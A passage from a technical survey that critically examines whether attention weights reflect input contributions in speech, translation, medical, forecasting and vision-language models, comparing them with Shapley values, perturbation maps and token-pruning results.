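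The size of the share is uncertain, for the same reasons as with MM-SHAP. A 40% share for noisy audio may partly measure how much the noise misleads the model. In the three models built on language models, audio and video have equal numbers of tokens, so random error in the estimates pulls the shares towards 50%. Two sampling methods gave similar results, but both would have this bias. The paper calls its 2,000 samples orderings in one place and combinations in another. If they are combinations, they allow only about 13 passes through the 150 features of a six-second recording.

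Removing a whole modality showed a much larger imbalance between audio and video. In clean conditions, dropping the video barely changed the word error rate, even in models where video's Shapley share was about a third, but dropping the audio raised the error rate by a factor of ten to a hundred in most models.

The shares also did not predict which transcriptions would be wrong. At a given noise level, audio's share usually differed by only 3 to 7 percentage points between well and badly transcribed recordings, compared with up to 27 points between noise levels. In clean sound, audio's share rose as the model wrote its transcription, from 65% to 71% in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR, but stayed nearly constant in AV-HuBERT. A single figure for the whole recording does not show these changes within it, and neither would an attention mass averaged over all queries.

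Only some of the designs allow a meaningful comparison between attention and contribution. Whisper-Flamingo has separate cross-attention for audio and video, so its attention weights cannot be used to rank one against the other. Llama-AVSR and Omni-AVSR put both into one sequence with equal numbers of tokens. Uniform attention would give the two modalities equal mass, so these models would suit a direct test of whether attention mass on audio falls as audio's contribution falls.

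### Images and patient records in medical models

Medical models show how much contributions depend on the trained network. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, measured them by occlusion. They masked one part of the input at a time, such as an image patch, a word or an entry in a patient's record, and added up the absolute changes in the output. If $p_0$ is the original output and $p_{i,l}$ the output with part $l$ of modality $i$ masked, the modality's share is

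$$m_i = \frac{\sum_l |p_0 - p_{i,l}|}{\sum_j \sum_l |p_0 - p_{j,l}|},$$

with the changes summed over output classes and averaged over patients. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) They chose this method partly because they consider attention-based measures inadequate, a judgement they take from earlier work.

The first task was to identify chest conditions from an X-ray and a written report. Four networks produced very different shares from the same data.

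| Network | Fusion | Image share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and LLaMA II | Cross-attention | 13% | 0.966 |
| ResNet and LLaMA II | Cross-attention | 18% | 0.927 |
| ResNet and a small network | Small network | 59% | 0.892 |
| ViT and a small network | Small network | 2% | 0.904 |

The network that used the image most was the least accurate. A model with the same kind of text encoder, given only the report, reached 0.921, so adding the X-ray changed the outputs a great deal without improving them.

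The opposite happened when models used scans and records of patients with head and neck tumours to predict the time until relapse. One fusion model had an image share of 0%. It put 60.5% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, while an image-only model with the same kind of encoder managed 67.8% and a records-only model 57.2%. Fusion training had apparently produced a model that ignored its more useful input, so a clinician would be wrong to infer from single-modality accuracy that the scan drove the prediction.

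Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that very small masks underestimate the image's contribution because each hides too little. But redundancy causes the same problem with larger masks, for instance when a shadow on the lung spans two patches. The shares therefore depend on how the researcher divides each modality. For the eye dataset, the same study compared 240 image patches with 7 entries from a record.

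One X-ray also shows why a word's contribution must be reported for a specific output. The patient had a catheter, and the correct label was "support devices". For that label, "catheter" was the most influential word in the report. Averaged over all 14 labels, it was the least influential, and "no" and "acute" came first. A model that scores every label in one run has only one set of attention weights. Those weights cannot rank "catheter" both first and last, so their ranking must be wrong for the single label, the 14-label average, or both.

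### Variable-selection weights in forecasting models

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model by Lim and colleagues, calculates a selection weight for each named variable before it mixes information across time steps. For both reasons, these variable-selection weights seem more likely than ordinary attention weights to measure contributions. Comparing them with Shapley values shows when the two measures would agree.

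Suppose the forecast depends linearly on the weighted sum of the processed variables, and let $a_j(x_j)$ be the amount that variable $j$ adds per unit of weight. If the weights $w_j$ stay fixed and missing variables take values from other examples, the Shapley value of variable $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j \big( a_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[a_j] \big) .$$

The weight is therefore a coefficient, and the contribution also depends on how far the variable is from its average. Suppose a holiday indicator has a weight of 0.2, and the value it multiplies is 5 on the 3% of days that are holidays and 0 otherwise. An oil price has a weight of 0.1, and the value it multiplies typically differs from its average by 1. On a holiday, the indicator contributes 0.97. Averaged over the year, its absolute contribution is only 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the oil price, so the oil price matters more on a typical day despite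 having half the weight.

In the real model, a variable can also shift the weights of the others, so it can matter even if its own weight is close to zero. For example, last week's sales might add 2 per unit of weight and last year's sales 6. A promotion flag has zero weight, but switching it on lowers the weight on last week's sales from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises the weight on last year's from 0.1 to 0.9. The forecast then rises from 2.4 to 5.6. The flag causes the entire change, but a chart of selection weights would show it as irrelevant.

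Both gaps can vary in size between models, so a high correlation between selection weights and Shapley values in one forecasting model would not guarantee a high correlation in another. The correlation should be highest when the processed variables vary by similar amounts and the weights hardly change from one example to the next. The second condition is easy to check from the weights alone, but checking the first requires the processed vectors and the direction in which they move the forecast, which most published charts of variable importance leave out.

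## Evidence from speech recognition and translation

Many speech recognition and translation models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a recording or a source sentence into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder writes the output token by token, drawing on those vectors through cross-attention. Suppose a speaker says "the bus is red". While the decoder writes "red", its attention weights form a curve over the recording. One possible interpretation is that the peak marks the sound that produced the word. *NPUsper* (2026) adopts this interpretation in a system for running the speech recogniser Whisper on mobile devices. The system uses cross-attention as a sign of which audio frames contributed to each token, and discards tokens that seem to have no basis in the audio.

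Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. They say nobody had verified it for speech. All the weights fall on the recording, so the test covers only which moments in the recording mattered for each word.

### Relevance maps from masked sound

Papi and colleagues used three models. The base model has 125 million parameters, was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech, and transcribes English. The small and large models have 474 and 878 million parameters and were trained on more than 150,000 hours of English and Italian speech. They transcribe both languages and translate between them. The test recordings were speeches from the European Parliament, about 3 hours in English and 6 in Italian.

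To find out which sounds mattered, the researchers used SPES, a perturbation method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SPES*. It works on the spectrogram, a grid that shows the energy at each moment and frequency:

1. Divide the spectrogram into patches of similar energy, so that a patch might follow one harmonic of the voice.
2. Mask each patch with a probability of one half, setting it to the recording's mean energy.
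3. Run the model with the earlier output tokens unchanged, and measure how far the probabilities for the next token have moved.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times, and give each cell of the grid the average movement over the runs in which it was masked.

If $P$ is the original distribution over the next token, $P_n$ the distribution in run $n$, and $m_n$ is 0 when the cell is masked and 1 when it is not, the cell's relevance is

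$$S = \frac{\sum_n r_n (1 - m_n)}{\sum_n (1 - m_n)}, \qquad r_n = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_n).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Fucci and colleagues preferred it to the drop in the chosen token's probability because the vocabulary has thousands of tokens and masking can also raise the probabilities of other tokens. But because KL is never negative, the map cannot distinguish sounds that supported "red" from sounds that counted against it.

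The method masks about half of the patches at a time, so the runs that mask two redundant sounds together reveal contributions that simpler ablations can miss. The masked input is also more familiar to the model than with those ablations, because SpecAugment, a common training technique, blanks out parts of spectrograms in the same way.

### Agreement by head and layer

The attention weights have one value for every 40 milliseconds of sound and none for frequency, so the researchers reduced the maps to the same resolution by taking the highest relevance in each 40-millisecond window. For each recording, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and the reduced maps over all pairs of output token and window. This correlation measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. The table gives the results for the base model. The last column compares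 attention with a second set of maps, which the researchers made by masking the encoder's output instead of the sound.

| Decoder layer | Single heads, input | Average of heads, input | Average of heads, encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.17 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.443 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.578 | 0.745 |
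| 6 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| Average of all layers | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.577 | 0.752 |

In every layer except the third, the average of the heads matched the input maps better than any single head did. In the last layer, no head exceeded 0.52, but their average reached 0.588, the highest value for the input. The heads probably pick up different relevant sounds, and averaging cancels some of their noise.

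The first two layers hardly agree with the maps, and work on translation suggests a reason. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, note that early layers tend to align with the token the decoder has just received, and late layers with the token it is about to output. In the speech model, the early layers may therefore still be attending to "is" when the decoder is about to output "red".

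The larger models gave similar results. When attention was averaged over all layers, its correlation with the input maps was 0.62 to 0.63 for English transcription and 0.49 to 0.55 for Italian transcription and both directions of translation. Averaging the heads of a late layer, or of all layers, is therefore a better way to use attention in such a model than picking one head.

### Two choices behind the correlation

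Papi and colleagues chose Pearson correlation over rank measures such as Kendall's τ because most moments of a recording are irrelevant to any given word, so the ranking of those moments is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had considered the same problem with τ. But Pearson correlation depends on the size of the values, and so on how the researchers processed them. On the development data, with the same model and weights, averaging relevance within each window instead of taking the maximum lowered the last layer's correlation from 0.582 to 0.466.

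The researchers also corrected for attention sinks by rescaling the attention weights frame by frame to a common mean and variance, so that a frame with a large weight for every token no longer stands out. This keeps a sink from dominating the correlation, but it hides any frame that does matter for every token. It may also magnify small fluctuations on frames that receive little attention from any token. The reported correlations therefore apply to the rescaled weights, and a heatmap of the raw weights might agree less well with the maps.

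The attention weights and the relevance maps both follow the order of the speech, linking early sounds to early words. This shared pattern alone could account for some of the correlation between them. One could check by correlating the relevance maps with a simple chart of when each word was spoken. If that correlation also reached 0.5, the attention weights would add little information beyond the timing of the words.

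### Context mixing in the encoder

Context mixing in the encoder may explain some of the disagreement with the input maps. In these models, the convolution in each encoder layer spans 31 positions, or about 1.2 seconds, and self-attention can reach the whole recording. The encoder output weighted at the moment of "red" may therefore include information from the sound of "bus".

Masking the encoder's output avoids this problem, because the maps and attention weights then refer to the same vectors. Agreement improved in every model and task, by 0.03 to 0.18. For the base model, the correlation for attention averaged over all layers rose from 0.577 to 0.752. Papi and colleagues attribute the increase to context mixing.

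Mixing is probably part of the reason, but the two sets of maps differ in other ways. The encoder's output has no frequency axis, so its maps did not need to be reduced to one value per window. The choice of reduction alone had shifted correlations by more than 0.1. The researchers also masked 70% of the encoder's vectors at a time, compared with 50% of the patches. The increase is therefore only a rough estimate of the effect of mixing. Masking one moment of sound and recording which of the encoder's vectors change would measure that effect more directly.

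Even at the encoder's output, the agreement is far from perfect. Unequal value vectors could explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is that the decoder's earlier positions also attend to the recording and pass information from it to later positions. Masking a vector captures its effect through all these positions, whereas the attention weights for "red" cover only the position that outputs "red".

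### Reading a correlation of 0.5

Papi and colleagues find correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 and conclude that attention accounts for 49% to 63% of the input's relevance, which is the "half" in their title. But a correlation is not a percentage. Its square gives the share of variance that a straight-line prediction would explain, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. The base model's best input result, 0.588, corresponds to 35%, and the 0.752 at the encoder's output corresponds to 57%.

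Neither figure is a share of causal contribution. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, 10 of them equally relevant to a word and the rest irrelevant, and attention is spread evenly over some of the frames.

| Frames with attention | Relevant frames among them | Share of relevance covered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 0.53 |

In the first case, attention covers all the relevant frames but also irrelevant ones. In the last, it falls only on relevant frames but misses most of them. The correlations are nearly the same, so a correlation near 0.5 can occur when attention covers anywhere from a third of the relevance to all of it.

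SPES cuts a recording into 400 to 600 patches per second of sound, up to a limit of 4,500, and estimates all their effects from 20,000 random masks. Noise in these estimates would also lower the correlation, even if attention reflected relevance perfectly. Papi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting maps are only an approximate standard. The result supports the more modest conclusion that attention in these models is related to relevance but is a poor substitute for measuring it.

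### Deletion scores and computing time

In a deletion test, which does not rely on correlations, the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5% and tracked the word error rate. A good ranking makes errors rise quickly, which gives a score closer to 100. For the base model, attention scored 41.2, the relevance maps reduced to one value per window scored 52.9, and the full-resolution maps scored 91.3.

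At the same resolution, attention was 11.7 points behind the reduced maps. The full maps were another 38.4 points ahead, so most of attention's disadvantage comes from having no frequency axis. In the paper's example maps, relevance is concentrated below 2,000 hertz, where many of the resonances of speech lie, and attention weights cannot represent this.

The second gap is partly due to the test itself. Deleting a twentieth of the time frames silences a few words completely, whereas deleting a twentieth of the time-frequency cells can remove the strongest part of every word. The test also favors SPES over attention because it removes sound by setting it to zero, as SPES does when building its maps. Papi and colleagues do not report a score for deleting frames in random order, so it's hard to tell how much of attention's 41.2 reflects a good ranking.

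Attention is far cheaper. On one graphics processor, transcribing the English test set with the base model took about 2.5 minutes, and the attention weights came with it. The relevance maps took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. The gap widens with the size of the model:

| Model | Inference with attention | Relevance maps |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.5 minutes | 27 hours |
| Small | 3 to 5.5 minutes | 3 to 4 days |
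| Large | 3 to 6.5 minutes | 6 to 8 days |

SPES took 27 hours on the 1,130 English recordings, an average of less than a minute and a half each. The time it needs grows with the square of a recording's length. It is too slow for live captions, but not for investigating a single disputed transcript.

### Attention and word alignment in translation

Machine translation researchers faced a similar question earlier. They had hoped that cross-attention would show which source word each translated word came from, but a review, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quotes a 2017 finding by Koehn and Knowles that attention can diverge dramatically from word alignment. To find out why, Ferrando and Costa-jussà later trained a six-layer transformer to translate German into English and compared its attention with alignments that people had marked in 508 sentence pairs.

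In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 47.7%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++, a statistical alignment program. Kobayashi and colleagues reported a much lower rate for attention weights, 29.8%, because their figure is for the word the decoder has just received rather than the one it is about to write. In 60.6% of the errors, the largest weight was on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker.

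These final tokens are attention sinks. The end-of-sentence marker's value vector had a length of almost zero in every head, so attending to it adds almost nothing from the German sentence. The residual connection then passes on mainly the decoder's information from the English words so far. In one of the five models, which the researchers trained from different random starting points, the full stop was the sink instead.

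The pattern appears with words that the English context largely determines. After "ladies and", the model can predict "gentlemen" with little information from the German. To measure this, the researchers added a little random noise to either the German words or the earlier English words and recorded how much the probability of the next word varied. Noise in the English words had a large effect on the probability of "gentlemen", and the attention weight for that word was mostly on the final tokens. Across the test set, 49.1% of adpositions, such as "by" and "for", placed more than half of their weight on the final tokens, compared with 4.5% of auxiliary verbs.

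Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention largely explains the model's predictions, even though it aligns words badly. This is a strong claim given that their evidence is mainly a detailed analysis of one sentence and counts by part of speech. Adding slight noise also measures only local sensitivity, not the effect of removing a word. But the mechanism is convincing and useful for models with two streams. The share of cross-attention weight on a sink token can indicate how little the source contributes. Identifying the sink requires the value vectors, because the weights alone do not show which token it is.

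Correcting for sinks can therefore remove useful information. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on the final tokens, the alignment error rate fell to 39.3%, so the remaining weights located the German word more accurately, but they no longer showed whether the model had relied on it. The rescaling in the speech study may have a similar effect.

### Attribution maps as hints for a student model

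Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared attention with seven other attribution methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They extracted attribution maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and combined them with the attention scores of an untrained student model. A map that captures how the teacher links source and target words should help the student translate.

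The maps helped a great deal in the student's encoder. For German to English, the BLEU score rose from 25.8 without maps to 45.8 with either the teacher's attention or value zeroing. Value zeroing blanks one token's value vector at a time and measures the change in the other tokens. Grad-SHAP reached at most 29.1. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0 and nearly diagonal ones to 21.6, so the gain did not come from word order alone. The results were similar when the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one.

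This is evidence that attention maps are useful, but not that they are faithful. The student received a map calculated from the translation it had to produce, so a map could help by revealing the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe this as an idealised setting for comparing methods. They also trained a separate transformer to reconstruct each kind of map. The more reliably it recovered the three highest-ranked source words, the more that kind of map helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. Attention may therefore have done well because another transformer can easily reproduce it.

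Two further results suggest that attention is not a reliable map. When the teacher was mBART, a larger multilingual model, its attention fell heavily on the last source token. Adding these weights to the student's scores lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0, whereas value zeroing raised it to 43.4. The maps also rarely helped when the researchers inserted them into the student's cross-attention, where one would expect source-to-target links to be most useful. The researchers suspect that the maps no longer fit once the student's translation differed from the expected one.

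### Alignment and influence

A word is aligned with a stretch of sound if the speaker said the word during that stretch. A sound influences a word if changing the sound would change the model's output. In "the bus is red", the frames during which the speaker says "red" are aligned with the word, and they also determine whether the model writes "red" or "blue". But "red" sounds like the past tense "read", so the spelling depends on the earlier words "the bus is", which may influence the choice through the recording or through the text already written. In a familiar phrase such as "ladies and gentlemen", the model might write the last word correctly even if a cough covered it.

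Subtitle timestamps only require aligning words with the audio. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) selects the ten cross-attention heads whose weights best match known word timings, then trains their average to fall within the span of each word. This is a sensible use of attention because anyone can check the timestamps against the recording, and it doesn't matter whether the model used the audio at that point to choose the word. But because the weights are trained to match word timings, they are weaker evidence of influence. They would point to when "red" was spoken even if the context had determined the word.

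The heads that best locate a word in time are not necessarily the ones that best match its influence. The better agreement between averaged heads and relevance therefore does not directly support Papi and colleagues' suggestion that averaging could make timestamps more reliable. A system for timestamps should choose its heads by their timing errors.

Simultaneous translation, in which a model translates while the speaker is still talking, is a less clear case. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) describes models that decide when to write the next token $y_m$ from the attention mass on the latest $r$ of the $n$ frames received so far:

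$$A_{\text{recent}} = \sum_{j=n-r+1}^{n} \alpha_{mj} .$$

If the attention mass on the newest sound is large, the model waits for more speech. This rule assumes that attention shows which sounds influence a word, and that a word influenced by the newest sound might change once more sound arrives. The rule can be useful even if the assumption about influence is false, because researchers can judge it by the quality and delay of the translations.

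Explaining a model's output and checking it for invented words depend more directly on which inputs influenced it. In *Adapting Diarization-Conditioned Whisper for End-to-End Multi-Talker Speech Recognition*, Kocour, Karafiat and colleagues (2025) plot the last layer's attention for one meeting recording. Their model has a separate set of encoder vectors for each speaker, and they interpret the plot as showing that the decoder switches between speakers. But the encoder computes every set from the same mixed recording, so one speaker's vectors may also contain information about another's words. Removing one speaker's vectors and rerunning the decoder would show which words depend on them.

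*NPUsper* relies on the hypothesis that attention moves steadily forward through the audio for real words but not for invented ones. This may work as a filter, and its effectiveness could be measured by counting the invented words that remain. Passing the filter does not establish that the audio produced a word, since the model could predict the word from the preceding text while its attention still moves forward. To test a single doubtful word, one can silence the frames that attention points to and run the decoder again. If the model still outputs the word with the same confidence, the prediction did not depend on those frames.

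## Evidence from vision-language models

Most current vision-language models place the image and the question in one sequence, so image and text tokens share the same softmax and researchers can compare their attention masses. The input to LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, consists of a system prompt (a fixed text that precedes every input), 576 image tokens and the question, in that order. The model divides its attention among all three when it answers.

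### Moving attention between the system prompt, the image and the question

An input's share of attention does not measure how much the model relies on it. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the system prompt often received over 70% of the attention, although it is the same for every photograph. Much of that attention goes to attention sinks, such as the token that marks the start of the sequence.

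Chan and colleagues tested what this attention does in the last 8 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. They set all the weights on one group to zero and either left it at that or gave the lost weight to the other groups. In the proportional version, a group with mass $\alpha_r$ takes over its share of the mass $\alpha_s$ that group $s$ gives up:

$$\alpha_r' = \alpha_r + \alpha_s \, \frac{\alpha_r}{1 - \alpha_s} = \frac{\alpha_r}{1 - \alpha_s} .$$

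If the system prompt receives 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, excluding the system prompt and rescaling the rest to 100% would raise the image's share to 67% and the question's to 33%.

The test questions all had yes-or-no answers, and LLaVA-1.5 tends to say "yes". On HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and reasoning problems, it said "yes" to 89.8% of the questions, although "yes" was the correct answer to only 42.2% of them. It had no such bias on MME, a broader test with an emphasis on knowledge.

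| Change in the last eight layers | HallusionBench accuracy | HallusionBench "yes" answers | MME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| System weights removed, not redistributed | 45.7% | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| System to image and question in proportion | 53.3% | 59.6% | 72.8% |
| System to image | 51.5% | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| System to question | 58.0% | 39.1% | 61.3% |
| Question to image | 47.2% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
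| Image to question | 45.5% | 89.7% | 78.5% |
| Image to system | 45.4% | 88.8% | 78.9% |

Removing the attention weights on the system prompt without redistributing them hardly changed the answers. At least in these layers, a group of tokens can therefore receive a great deal of attention and have almost no effect on the answers.

Removing all attention to the image in the last eight layers also made little difference, lowering accuracy by at most 0.5 points on either benchmark. The model must still have used the photographs, because it reached 79% on MME, where always answering "yes" would score 50%. Earlier layers had probably already carried the image's information into the question's positions. An average of the image's attention mass over all 32 layers would therefore include eight layers in which that attention had almost no effect on accuracy.

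Changing the weights can still have a large effect. Moving the system prompt's attention to the image or the question changed many answers, and moving it to the question worked better on every benchmark except MME. Chan and colleagues conclude that attention wasted on the system prompt deprives both other inputs, and that too little attention to the image cannot be the whole cause of the bias. The comparison between moving attention to the image and moving it to the question supports this conclusion, because both transfers move the same amount. Their comparison between the question and the system prompt as sources of attention for the image is weaker because, with the shares in the example above, the question's attention could raise the image's share only from 20% to 30%, while the system prompt's could raise it to 90%.

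It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better use of the inputs. Always answering "no" on HallusionBench would score 57.8%, almost the same as the best transfer. Guessing at random, but answering "yes" as often as the model did, would score 43.8% before that transfer and 51.7% after it. The model's margin over such guessing therefore grew only from 1.9 to 6.3 points, and part of the 12-point gain comes from a change in how often the model answers "yes".

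Chan and colleagues explain the loss on MME differently. They propose that system attention encourages coarse summaries of the inputs, which are enough to recognise a landmark but not to spot a small difference between two pictures. As they predicted, redistribution made the image and text vectors less similar. But the model also answered "yes" less often on every benchmark, which would raise scores where it had said "yes" too often and lower them elsewhere. To separate the explanations, one could lower the score of "yes" by a fixed amount, leaving attention unchanged, and check whether the same gains and losses appear.

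Attention sinks also occur within the image. *See What You Are Told* (2025), by Seil Kang and colleagues, examines these sinks, and Chan and colleagues cite it among studies that try to reduce false statements by moving attention weight away from sinks. Heatmaps of LLaVA-1.5 in *LearnPruner* (2026), by Takezoe, Li and colleagues, show that uninformative regions receive most of the attention from the text in both early and late layers. Even when an image receives a large share of the attention, most of that share may therefore fall on uninformative regions, such as empty sky.

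### Attention peaks during a response

Changes in attention mass may be more informative than its level. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tracked attention during responses that required the image at one point and the text at another. In their main task, the model received a photograph of a fruit and a maths puzzle, and had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. Neither input contained information about the other's answer.

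Researchers measured attention as a model named a fruit in an image and solved a puzzle with a numerical answer. For each token of the response, they averaged attention over all layers and heads and summed it within each part of the input. In one example, the first marker of the sequence received about 30% of the attention despite having no useful content. They therefore subtracted each part's average over all tokens and examples, which removes an attention sink of constant strength. The remaining attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it gave the number. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the order of the peaks. Four models from two families showed similar patterns.

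Gupta and colleagues then tested the attention peaks by blocking access to the image. Lazy blocking, as they call it, blocks the image only from the position about to produce a token, so image information can still reach that position through others. Their method, total blocking, blocks the image from every position after it. They report that blocking the image at its attention peaks severely impairs generation. Some responses relied on what was likely without the image, and others denied that there was any visual content. Smaller models sometimes drew on the puzzle instead, while stronger ones could recover later in the response.

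This is good evidence that the peaks occur when the model needs the image, but weaker evidence about the connections that produce them, because total blocking also closes the indirect routes. Comparing total blocking with lazy blocking at the same token would show how much those connections contribute on their own, although redundancy between routes could hide part of their effect. The model would fail to name the fruit without the image whether or not attention had peaked, so the useful control is to block the image at tokens where attention is low. Gupta and colleagues' design includes blocking at different stages of the response.

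They also tried the opposite intervention, multiplying the weights on one part of the input by a factor $\beta$ and rescaling all the weights to sum to one. If that part starts with mass $\alpha$, each of its weights grows by

$$\frac{\beta}{1 - \alpha + \beta\alpha} .$$

Doubling an input's attention weights and then renormalizing multiplies them by 1.8 if the input started with 10% of the total attention, but only by 1.25 if it started with 60%. Boosting the relevant input at the right moment improved the models' performance significantly. Attention is easy to interpret in the fruit task because each answer depends on a single input. But to answer a question about a bus, the model has to combine the picture with the question, and a peak in attention on one doesn't show how much the other contributed. MM-SHAP or an exact Shapley calculation over the two modalities would measure their contributions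 more directly.

### Deleting the least attended image tokens

Attention weights can also be a poor guide to which parts of an image matter. Token pruning, a technique for speeding up models, tests this. It ranks the image tokens by attention, deletes the lowest-ranked ones and runs the rest of the model without them. If the ranking is good, the model should lose little accuracy, and less than if the same number of tokens had been deleted at random.

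Later studies usually use FastV (2024) as a baseline. It ranks image tokens by attention and prunes the lowest-ranked ones after the second layer of the language model. Two papers from December 2024 reached different conclusions about this kind of ranking in LLaVA-1.5. In *Pruning All-Rounder*, Suo, Ma and colleagues (2024) kept 10%, 20% or 30% of the image tokens and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. FastV's ranking beat random deletion "by a large margin". Adding random noise to the ranking sometimes improved accuracy further, so attention was a useful guide but missed better combinations of tokens.

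*Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found a strong positional bias instead. The language model's position encoding weakens attention over distance. Because the question comes after the image, the last image tokens, which cover the bottom of the picture, receive extra attention. In one example, FastV kept the lower part of a street scene and discarded the iron in a man's hand that the question was about. When the researchers kept only one quarter of the image tokens at a time in the early layers, tokens from the centre gave the best results, although those at the end had received the most attention. The bias weakened after the tenth layer.

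Removing the effect of position from the attention scores improved pruning on every benchmark Zhang and colleagues tested. But pruning by the corrected scores still did worse than random deletion on some benchmarks, especially POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. They attribute part of this to attention being spread too evenly over the image to single out important tokens. Ranking by attention from the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it, gave the best results on all the benchmarks. This ranking used the attention of a summary token, which many encoders add to the image patches. In this encoder, a fifth of the patches received about 80% of that token's attention.

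More recent work qualifies both of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions. Takezoe and colleagues separated the attention that image tokens receive from other image tokens from the attention they receive from the question. The positional bias was strong in attention from the image and much milder in attention from the question. They then used attention maps from different layers to choose which 90% of the image tokens to delete at layer 2, so that only the quality of the ranking varied. Attention from the question worked better than attention from the image at almost every layer. From layer 8 onwards it preserved over 95% of the model's original performance, but it became much less reliable in the deepest layers.

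Takezoe and colleagues found less favourable results for the encoder's summary token. They used a segmentation program to mark the objects in each picture. Restricting the summary token's choices to those objects consistently improved pruning, and choosing object tokens at random worked about as well as using the summary token's attention over the whole picture. They therefore trained a small network to select tokens after the encoder. For a second round of pruning at layer 12, they still used attention from the question, because a trained selector that also used the tokens' content did no better there.

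### Single-token effects with several images

The most negative result comes from models that answer questions about several pictures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, measured the effect of each image token on the score $\ell$ of the correct answer. They replaced missing tokens with zeros and used two measures for token $k$ among all image tokens $V$:

$$I_k^{\text{in}} = \ell(\{k\}) - \ell(\varnothing), \qquad I_k^{\text{del}} = \ell(V) - \ell(V \setminus \{k\}) .$$

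A token's effect can be measured by restoring it to an otherwise empty picture or by deleting it from the full picture. For each measure, the effects were summed over the 4.6% of tokens that each pruning method kept. By both measures, FastV and VisionZip, which uses encoder attention, were only marginally better than random selection.

The deletion and restoration measures are the two extreme cases of a Shapley calculation, in which a token is added back last or first. Neither is designed to be summed over many overlapping tokens. Suppose 20 patches show the same red bus and any one of them is enough for "red". Deleting any one patch has no effect, so a method gets no credit for keeping a bus patch. Restoring any one patch alone has the full effect, so a method that keeps all 20 gets 20 times the credit of one that keeps a single bus patch and uses the other places for the rest of the scene.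 A method can therefore score poorly on these sums and still keep a good set of tokens.

The accuracy of the pruned models suggests that this happened to some extent. With only 4.6% of the image tokens kept, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 40.1% over four benchmarks with random selection, 44.9% with FastV and 46.8% with VisionZip. Lee and colleagues' own method, which doesn't use attention, reached 50.7%, and the full model reached 63.1%. Selecting tokens by attention worked better than selecting them at random, but it recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost with random pruning.

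Some of the remaining gap relates to how the methods divide their tokens among the images. Attention from the question favoured the first and last images over those in the middle, and became nearly uniform across images as their number grew. Lee and colleagues' method gives each image an equal share of the token budget. Its accuracy was 48.8% without this equal split, so attention-based methods might also improve if they ranked tokens within each image.

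### Why the pruning results conflict

*SlimVLM* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes attention heads and other parts of the network, using selected image tokens only to estimate which parts are dispensable. With 20% of the network removed, LLaVA-1.5 kept 92.4% of its performance when the estimate used the most attended fifth of the tokens, 89.3% with the middle fifth and 84.8% with the least attended fifth. The 7.6-point difference between the top and bottom fifths is weaker support for attention than it looks, because the method doesn't delete tokens when the model answers questions.

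The number of image tokens mattered much more than which ones the method chose. Performance was 73.3% when the estimate used all the image tokens, 89.5% when it used a random selection with as many tokens as the question, and 91.6% when it selected the same number by attention. Most of the improvement therefore came from preventing the image tokens from outnumbering the text tokens.

| Study | Attention and setting | Compared with random selection |
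|---|---|---|
| Suo and colleagues | Early layer of the language model, 10–30% of tokens kept, average of five benchmarks | Clearly better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language model, corrected for position, separate benchmarks | Better on some, worse on others |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model or encoder, 4.6% kept, several images | 5 to 7 points more accurate, marginally better on single-token effects |
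| Wen and colleagues | Each layer of the language model, to decide which parts of the network to remove | 2 points better |

The first two studies used the same model, so other differences must explain their disagreement. One is that an average over five benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them, such as POPE. Another is what each study means by "attention". Zhang and colleagues use the attention from the last text token and present this as following FastV. Takezoe and colleagues describe FastV as averaging over all other tokens, while Lee and colleagues describe it as using only tokens outside the image. Takezoe and colleagues found that the choice between image and text queries strongly affects the ranking, so studies that seem to test the same method may be testing different weights.

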